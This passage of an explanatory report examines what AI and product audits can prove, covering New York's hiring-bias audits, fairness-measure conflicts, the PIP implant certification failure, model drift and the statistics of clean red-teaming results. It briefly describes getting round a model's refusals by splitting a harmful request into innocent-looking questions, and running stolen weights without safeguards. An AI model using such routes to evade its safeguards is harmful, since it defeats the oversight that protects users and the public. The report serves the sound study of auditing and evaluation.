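Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from the period up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a single audit can report dozens of ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

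They also found that 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how far each ratio would move if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose another 50 people had applied for the supervisor job without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 68/450 = 15.1% and the impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.76. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 118/450 = 26.2% and the ratio 1.31. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

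Some audits used no data from real applicants. DCWP allows "test data" when an employer has too little historical data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can comply with the rule yet provide no useful evidence about the tool.

### Disagreement about conformance

One argument for modest criteria is that different auditors should reach the same answer. New York has some evidence on this, because two public bodies checked the same set of published audits. DCWP reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Comptroller's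 December 2025 report. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The criteria may not explain the whole difference. The Comptroller found that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so a more careful review might have found more. Complaints were not a reliable way to catch violations either. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate all of the potential violations.

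### When fairness measures conflict

A city that wanted a better measure of fairness than the impact ratio could choose from several, but a tool usually can't satisfy them all. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job. In group A, 60 people could do the job well, compared with 30 in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B have worked in a warehouse. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of those who could do the job well and 20% of the others.

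| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Other applicants selected | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of able applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are able | 86% | 63% |

An auditor who compares error rates would call the tool fair, because an able applicant has the same chance of being recommended in either group. An auditor who calculates the impact ratio gets 38/56 = 0.68, well below 0.8. A third auditor might object that a recommendation is less reliable in group B, where 37% of the people recommended can't do the job well.

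Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is able, *t* the share of able applicants whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of the others whom it selects. The group's selection rate is then

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*. Such a tool is useless because it selects able applicants no more often than other applicants. Even a perfect tool, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.5. Raising the ratio to 0.8 without turning away anyone able would require selecting 18 people from group B who can't do the job well.

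The third measure also conflicts with equal error rates. Among the people selected, the odds of being able are *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*, or 6 to 1 in group A and about 1.7 to 1 in group B. If the tool makes any false selections, equal error rates produce unequal odds whenever the groups differ in *p*.

Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an opinion piece in ICLR Blogposts, calls this choice political and argues that auditors tend to choose measures their clients will pass. The incentive is real, but the piece offers little evidence of how often this happens. Local Law 144 specifies the measure, although Cen and Alur note that auditors must still decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city chose the only measure of the three that an auditor can calculate without knowing who can do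 the job. This makes the audits cheap and feasible, but they can't reveal anything about adequacy.

### Criteria that developers write themselves

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, increasingly face laws that use the companies' own documents as the criteria. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's Senate Bill 53 leaves developers to design and disclose their own practices for managing risk, and gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

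There is a reasonable case for this approach, since developers have much of the relevant expertise and AI changes so fast that a detailed rule could soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* presents the California law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, a more modest aim than guaranteeing safety.

A published framework also gives an auditor something to check, provided its promises are definite. Suppose a developer promises to assess whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon and to apply "appropriate safeguards". An auditor who finds an assessment and a safeguard will have to report conformity, much as with the word "address" in ASB 018. If the developer instead promises to release a model only if its safeguards block at least 99% of the dangerous requests in a fixed test, and they block 98%, the auditor can report a failure. Because the threshold is published,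 outsiders would also notice if the developer lowered it after seeing the result.

But the second developer could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model. If each dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer chose the 99% threshold, and an auditor who only checks whether the model meets it has no basis for objecting to the threshold itself.

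A developer that makes specific promises also risks findings of failure that it could avoid by making vague ones. A law that uses the developer's framework as its criterion therefore rewards vague frameworks, unless the state requires a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the choices California must make early.

A law that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). If the auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework, a favourable report will mean that the company kept its promises. That would be worth knowing, because outsiders currently have to take much of this on trust. To judge whether the promises are good enough, the auditors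 would need a criterion from outside the framework, such as the maximum risk of mass casualties that the state will tolerate.

### Tightening the criteria

One response is to write better criteria. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies state the outcome they want at each stage of an audit, then check whether an audit could comply without achieving it. If it could, the standard should specify who does the work, the minimum they must do and the intermediate steps.

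For ASB 018, this might mean replacing the requirement to "address" accuracy and the other properties with a sequence like this:

1. The laboratory lists the types of sample it intends to analyse.
2. Before testing, it states the highest error rates it will accept for each type.
3. Its own analysts, and not the software's developer, estimate the number of contributors in each test sample.
4. It measures the error rates with those estimates.
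5. It publishes the types of sample that failed and does not use the software on them.

A laboratory could not comply with these requirements by running two samples. They would also give courts the limits that the five reports lacked.

Standards bodies often keep their wording loose because laboratories differ and auditors need room for judgement. Jin and colleagues answer that a standard can be specific about some things and flexible about others. A laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures need not test them, but it should have to say so. The standard can also require every laboratory to state a maximum error rate without setting that rate itself.

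A harder problem is that people adapt to whatever the criteria measure. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that measurements become less reliable as people use them for decisions, especially near a threshold. If New York made 0.8 a pass mark, vendors would have a reason to adjust their tools until the tools scored 0.81, and employers to pool data in whichever way helped them pass. A criterion that measured job performance would be harder to satisfy without improving the tool, but it would cost much more to check.

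Someone also has to decide what error rates are acceptable. At Maryland's highest false positive rate, 1.3%, the software would wrongly link about 13 of every 1,000 people who had not contributed to a sample. Many of these links might be weak, and New York's laboratory treats likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. Even so, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could easily disagree about whether 1.3% is acceptable, and none of the five reports mentions what either would think. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies include people other than the standard's users, particularly defence lawyers, because laboratories that have to follow a standard will tend to prefer a flexible one.

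## Which parts, uses and dates a finding covers

An audit's findings apply only to what the auditors examined, however good its criteria are. The employer's audit covered version 3 of the ranking tool, for one vacancy, during a six-month period. Even if every finding in the report is correct, the vendor could mislead its next customer by advertising "audited hiring software". The customer may assume that the auditors also examined version 4, the vendor's video-interview product and how the vendor stores applicants' data.

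Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by treating one part of a system or company as enough to assess the whole. They think the error is especially likely with frontier AI developers. Many of these companies' systems are private and change quickly, and auditors can easily end up examining what is most visible instead of what is most dangerous.

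### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

Auditors may examine only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer usually has many others, such as research models, previews for business partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In a smaller-scale example, Wilson and Mislove audited only one pymetrics product because they lacked access to the others, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They were open about this, but someone who heard only that "pymetrics passed an audit" could easily have thought the audit covered everything the company sold.

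A second error comes from a system's configuration, which includes the standing instructions a company gives a model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use. Suppose auditors test a chatbot that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer lets it send email. The model is the same, but it can now do harm that the auditors had no reason to test for. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The term also covers cases where auditors test a different setup from the one in real use, as two of the DNA laboratories did when they gave STRmix the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate.

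Safe components can also make an unsafe system. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison but answer ten innocent-looking questions, in separate chats, that add up to the same explanation. The ranking tool's trouble with screen-reading software could arise in the same way if the form works for most people but leaves applications from people who use that software incomplete, and the tool correctly gives incomplete applications low scores. Judging a system by one component can also make it look worse than it is, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

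The fourth error is to assume that a finding about the security of a developer's public product also covers its internal systems. A developer may protect the product well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave its internal systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the public product's safeguards, so an auditor's correct finding that those safeguards work would no longer matter much.

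Brundage and colleagues conclude that the most important thing for auditors to assess is the whole company. Auditors would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and its governance, including who decides whether to release a model. This seems right for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a developer is, but it is less useful to an employer who has bought one product and needs detailed findings about it. The proposal allows narrower audits if the report lists the assumptions under which the audited part represents the company.

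### Models, products, processes and organisations

An audit of the ranking tool's vendor could have any of four objects, and each would leave different questions open.

| Object | A possible finding | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The scoring model ignores names and photographs | Whether the form, the cut-off or the recruiters disadvantage anyone |
| Product | Version 3 met the four-fifths rule for the supervisor vacancy | Other versions, vacancies and employers |
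| Process | The vendor has a procedure for testing each version before release | Whether a particular version is any good, and whether staff follow the procedure when no auditor is there |
| Organisation | The vendor knows which version each customer runs and who can change it | Most of the detail about any one product |

Some auditors combine several of these. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes a scheme by Mökander and colleagues with separate sub-audits for a model, the application a company makes from it, and the governance around both.

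People often mistake a finding about a process for a finding about a product. The ban on putting management-system marks on products is meant to prevent this confusion, which in medicine can hide a serious danger to patients.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed an independent certifier, called a "notified body", to approve its quality system and implant design. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The approved design specified a medical gel from the supplier Nusil. A criminal investigation established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

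In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe how PIP hid its use of cheap industrial silicone in implants. It kept its purchases of the silicone out of its books, falsified invoices, and filled some implants with the approved gel and others with the industrial one, apparently at random. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008 and issued a declaration of conformity each time. It announced every visit in advance and never physically inspected an implant.

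French inspectors discovered the PIP breast implant fraud in March 2010. According to DW's news report *PIP breast implants* (2021), it affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and a UK report later found that the implants ruptured twice as often as others.

TÜV Rheinland's own statement, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), describes the company's role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing the final products. This fairly describes a process audit. But a patient who knew that an independent body had approved PIP would probably have thought somebody had checked the implants.

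### What the courts required of the certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what duties a notified body had under the Medical Devices Directive.

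In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the judges held that:

- a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records
- if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations
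- the purpose of the notified body's involvement is to protect the people who end up using the devices
- national law decides when a notified body that culpably fails in its duties is liable to those people.

The second of these duties is weaker than it looks, because a certifier that only makes announced visits may never see the evidence that would oblige it to do more. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that a certifier is very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's through announced inspections alone. They add that certification is not designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

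National courts then reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. On the facts she was allowed to rely on, it could not find that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. France's Cour de cassation called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV never audited PIP's business records, but according to the court, the auditors acknowledged having checked the purchasing department's accounts. The court still overturned part of the lower court's ruling, because the lower court had blamed TÜV's failings for certification from April 2001, before the fraud began.

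Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that this judgment definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, but TÜV Rheinland called it another step in the dispute and noted that the case would return to an appeal court in Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two further French rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

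Auditors would have exposed PIP by comparing its purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants it made, because it could not have made 20,000 implants from gel it never bought. An auditor who read the written procedures would have found them in order, and one who tested a few implants might have picked ones with the approved gel. TÜV argued in court that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because auditors would have had to separate one gel from many other raw materials and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. This is a reasonable objection to making the comparison at every visit, but a weaker one for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel.

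Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check for AI companies, called compute accounting. Auditors would track how a developer used its computing power and see whether this matched the work it had declared. A large amount of unexplained computing might mean that the developer had trained an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically difficult to do well.

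### Auditing how the parts fit together

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* recounts that analysts blamed two failures of system integration. Boeing had changed how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. Aerospace companies have audited specifically for such problems since the 1960s. One principle of these audits is that detecting a system-wide fault requires testing the whole system.

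The review examined whether anything comparable existed for AI. It screened 4,259 documents, most of them found through database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that considered how an AI system's parts interact with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. To examine these three types of interaction in medicine, auditors might check whether patient records pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model, how doctors use that model's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first, and what happens when one AI system's summaries become another's input.

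Even these 58 documents mostly concerned other qualities. Technical performance appeared in 69.0% of them. The review identified only three qualities that were specific to integration:

- compatibility, which is whether the connections between parts work properly (10.3%)
- completeness, which is whether a process includes everything it needs (8.6%)
- oversight, which is whether someone has clear authority over decisions (6.9%).

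Many documents treated measurements of the model as if they described the whole system. For example, one claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity. Systems built around general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI made up 29.3% of the sample. When auditors examined general-purpose AI, they typically considered the model provider's risks separately from those of the company using the model. The two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other.

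The review relied on academic databases and found mostly proposals, so private auditors may be doing more than it found. But the authors chose the 58 documents because they dealt with integration, so audits in general are unlikely to do better.

### Findings go out of date

A correct finding about January to June remains true of those months, but it may stop being good evidence about how the system behaves now. This can happen quickly when a company rents its AI model from someone else.

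In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested language models as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 queries in total.

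A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the route Facchini had used. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. It still invested more in founders from elite universities, though their advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can change an AI service. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model, sometimes by redirecting requests to a successor. Either way, customers may be unable to tell from the responses that anything has changed. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice, but did not keep to the promised period in either of the two cases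 Facchini could check. Employers in New York City may rely on a hiring audit for up to a year.

The general finding held up much better over time than the numbers did. Every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, and in October 2026 the effect appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. A fund could therefore still learn from an old audit to expect this bias, but not how large the bias is now, which criteria like the four-fifths rule depend on.

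The study could compare only one model with itself a year later, so it can't establish a typical rate of change. Earlier research that Facchini cites is mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics and code very differently in June 2023 than in March, but another study found that GPT-3.5's responses to 18 managerial decision biases were largely consistent between an early and a late version.

A finding can also become outdated without any change to the system. The employer might start using the ranking tool to hire accountants, or applicants might begin writing their applications with AI, so that the phrases the tool rewards no longer distinguish them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes newly discovered methods of attack among the reasons to repeat an audit. A filter that blocked every known attack in March may not block one discovered in April.

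### Keeping a finding current

One remedy is to state in the report the conditions under which its findings hold. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate specify what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system, and what would count as a material change. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it.

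*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for qualifying software tools, under which approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant demonstrates that it is still valid. The paper proposes the same default for AI governance documents. Each would state which events end its validity, when it expires even if none of them occurs, and who is responsible for starting a new review. According to the paper, no current AI governance instrument does all this. New York's one-year limit on hiring audits sets an expiry date but does not end an audit's validity when the tool changes.

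Validity conditions can only cover changes that the auditors thought to list and that somebody notices. Unnoticed changes are a serious problem for rented models, so Facchini recommends that every response from a model identify the version that produced it.

A second remedy is to repeat the audit after certain events. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* lists retraining, model updates, changes in deployment and robustness failures as triggers, and also calls for new assessments at planned intervals. It is hard to decide how large a change must be to require a new audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on any. Even with a threshold, a developer could make twenty small changes that each fall below it and end up with a very different system that nobody has re-audited. The audit report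 should also specify any interactions between parts that the auditors couldn't test.

Repeat audits can also give wrong answers. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) examined audits that compare an updated model with the original to see whether a gap between groups has narrowed. Some ways of calculating the margin of error gave more definite verdicts than others, with both more correct verdicts and more mistakes, including false findings that the gap had narrowed. The study used only logistic regression, a simple statistical method, so the problem may be larger or smaller for other models.

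The third remedy, continuous monitoring, uses software to watch a system and alert someone when its behaviour or configuration departs from what the auditors approved. Brundage and colleagues would reserve this for things that change quickly. They suggest reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and assessing slower-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year.

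Monitoring can detect change much sooner than a yearly audit, but only in what it measures. TÜV's lawyers argued that the reported rupture rate for PIP's implants stayed at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. If they were right, someone monitoring these reports would have seen nothing unusual for about seven years of the fraud. Monitoring also compares a system with its state at the audit, so if the auditors missed a defect and the readings stay steady, monitoring will not reveal it.

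Facchini objects that proposals for continuous auditing usually leave the monitoring to the organisation using the system. An organisation that rents its model cannot control changes to the model or reliably detect them.

### The employer moves the cut-off

Suppose the employer advertises for more supervisors in July, after the audit, and gets another 1,000 applications that closely resemble the first 1,000. Managers complain that 188 interviews were too many, so the employer now interviews only the top 100. The vendor has not changed the tool, so it ranks people exactly as before.

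| Applicants interviewed | Men selected, of 600 | Women selected, of 400 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 306 (51%) | 194 (48.5%) | 0.95 |
| Top 188, as audited | 120 (20%) | 68 (17%) | 0.85 |
| Top 100, from July | 66 (11%) | 34 (8.5%) | 0.77 |

The tool met the four-fifths rule in the audit and now fails it. The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width and the women's average is slightly lower, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's always falls as the cut-off gets stricter.

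Whether anyone notices depends on how the auditors wrote their report. If the only condition they set is that the employer uses version 3, the finding still appears current. If they also specified the cut-off, the finding lapses in July, but they will not know to come back unless the employer tells them. Software that monitored the employer's log would report the 0.77, but only after the employer had chosen whom to interview. The alert would also depend partly on chance. With one more woman and one fewer man on the list, the ratio would be 0.81 and the software would report nothing.

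The auditors could have prevented most of this with little extra work. The log they used for the first audit contained every applicant's rank, so they could have calculated the ratio at several cut-offs and reported where it fell below 0.8.

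## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose auditors send a chatbot 10,000 requests and find nothing wrong with any of the answers. This doesn't prove that the chatbot never fails, because one that fails rarely could easily pass 10,000 tests by luck. The auditors need to work out how high the failure rate could be before luck stops being a reasonable explanation.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one request. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Auditors conventionally rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

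(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. A chatbot used ten million times a day could therefore still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which depends partly on what the auditors knew about the chatbot before they tested it.

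Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient has yet had a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their practice of reporting an upper limit on its rate. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations could still have a true death rate of nearly 10%.

The number of clean tests an auditor needs rises in proportion as the failure rate falls.

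| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 919 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The top row is the limit on risk suggested earlier for the applicant-ranking tool, that fewer than 1 in 200 qualified applicants lose an interview through its errors. An auditor could realistically check 598 qualified applicants. If the auditor found one error, checking about 950 applicants in total and finding no others would support the same limit.

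At the other extreme, a laboratory can satisfy the most permissive reading of ASB 018, the standard for DNA software, by testing two samples. If the software gets both right, its error rate could still be as high as 78%. This figure comes from the exact equation, because the approximation 3/*n* fails for such small numbers.

### One failure in a billion hours

The bottom row of the table matters in aviation, where regulators want a critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

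By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

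Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

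The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for every version. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

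Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working if it has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they calculated that the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. This observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting the same chance for the next billion.

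Most observers do have some prior opinion, perhaps because they know that the builders used good methods. Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to evidence about methods. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance of failure next time at 1 in 12, which is much too high for a flight control system. In another example, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million hours before failing must have expected roughly that before the test.

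These results limit what anyone can know before a system is in use, but they don't rule out extremely reliable software. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft had vindicated the safety claims their makers made in advance.

### Where testing is enough

Many systems are allowed to fail more often than once in a billion hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from experience at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that engineers can sometimes measure software reliability and should when they can. Ashmore says they commonly assign the software an implausibly low failure rate in their risk calculations instead, which may lead them to spend their effort improving the wrong component.

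Ashmore's team built an automated test system that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer could complete 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. If all of them passed, they would support a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence.

Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, for about 134 million combinations. The same computer could try them all in under four hours, so the result would not depend on sampling. The engineers would still have to trust the program that checks the answers, and the requirements could be wrong.

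This is a good argument that software reliability can sometimes be measured, but it doesn't contradict Butler and Finelli. Ashmore concedes that software running continuously in real time would need 4.61 million hours of testing to support a comparable claim, which is barely plausible.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station is an intermediate case. Its protection software acts only when the reactor needs protecting, so engineers can count those occasions, called demands, instead of hours. According to Littlewood, 46,000 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands, and engineers ran such a test on Sizewell B. Experts had earlier judged that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, because the tests they had were not statistically representative of real demands, but that figure turned out to be enough for the plant's safety case.

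In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that people had cited their earlier work as if it set a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can practically collect. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment then mattered more than the number of tests.

### What a clean result does to the odds

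*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean red-teaming result should change the odds that a system is dangerous. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI model into producing something harmful. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but the calculation shows which claims a given number of tests can support.

Suppose a dangerous model produces harmful output at rate *p*, and an acceptable model does so at the lower rate *rp*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability that the dangerous model passes all *n* tests, divided by the probability that the acceptable model does:

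Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds of danger by Λ gives the new odds, so if Λ is close to 1, the tests barely change them. AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean result on AdvBench gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that to 44%.

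Solving for *n* gives the number of tests needed to bring Λ down to a target τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

The target depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, it should require τ = 0.01, a hundredfold reduction in the odds. With *r* still at one half, this takes about 915 clean tests if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

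Kaur also runs the formula backwards. If auditors can afford 100,000 tests and only want to halve the odds of danger, the smallest dangerous rate they can deal with is

0.693/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000.

For rarer harms, even a clean set of 100,000 tests would not halve the odds. Halving is a lenient standard, and for a regulator who wants a hundredfold reduction, the boundary is about 9 in 100,000. But the budget of 100,000 tests is an assumption, and a developer that ran a million would lower either boundary tenfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often models produce such harms.

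### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure if the harm is common enough. The table shows how the odds change for someone who starts at even odds (1) and runs 520 tests. The acceptable rate is again half the dangerous one. The second row applies Kaur's formula to a rate between those in the paper.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Odds of danger after no failures | Odds of danger after one failure |
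|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a rate of 1 in 500, a clean result lowers the odds more than a single failure raises them. At 1 in 10,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, but a single failure nearly doubles them. A clean result and a single failure are equally informative at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000.

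For the top row, Kaur correctly reports that the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. But both results make danger less likely. In 520 tests, a dangerous model would have failed about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure is more typical of an acceptable model. Kaur's finding therefore does not mean that a clean result could cancel out an alarming discovery at this rate.

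The comparison also assumes that some rate of harm is acceptable. This makes sense for rude answers, but much less for working instructions for a nerve agent. Few people would be reassured that a model provides those half as often as a dangerous model does.

### Better tests instead of more tests

A few well-chosen tests can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose 1 in 500 applicants uses screen-reading software, and the ranking tool puts all of them at the bottom. An auditor who checks 600 applications at random has a 30% chance of including none of these applicants. An auditor who suspects the problem can fill in one application with a screen reader and check where the tool ranks it.

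Kaur generalises this by comparing how often a procedure finds harm in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean tests if a dangerous model produced harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

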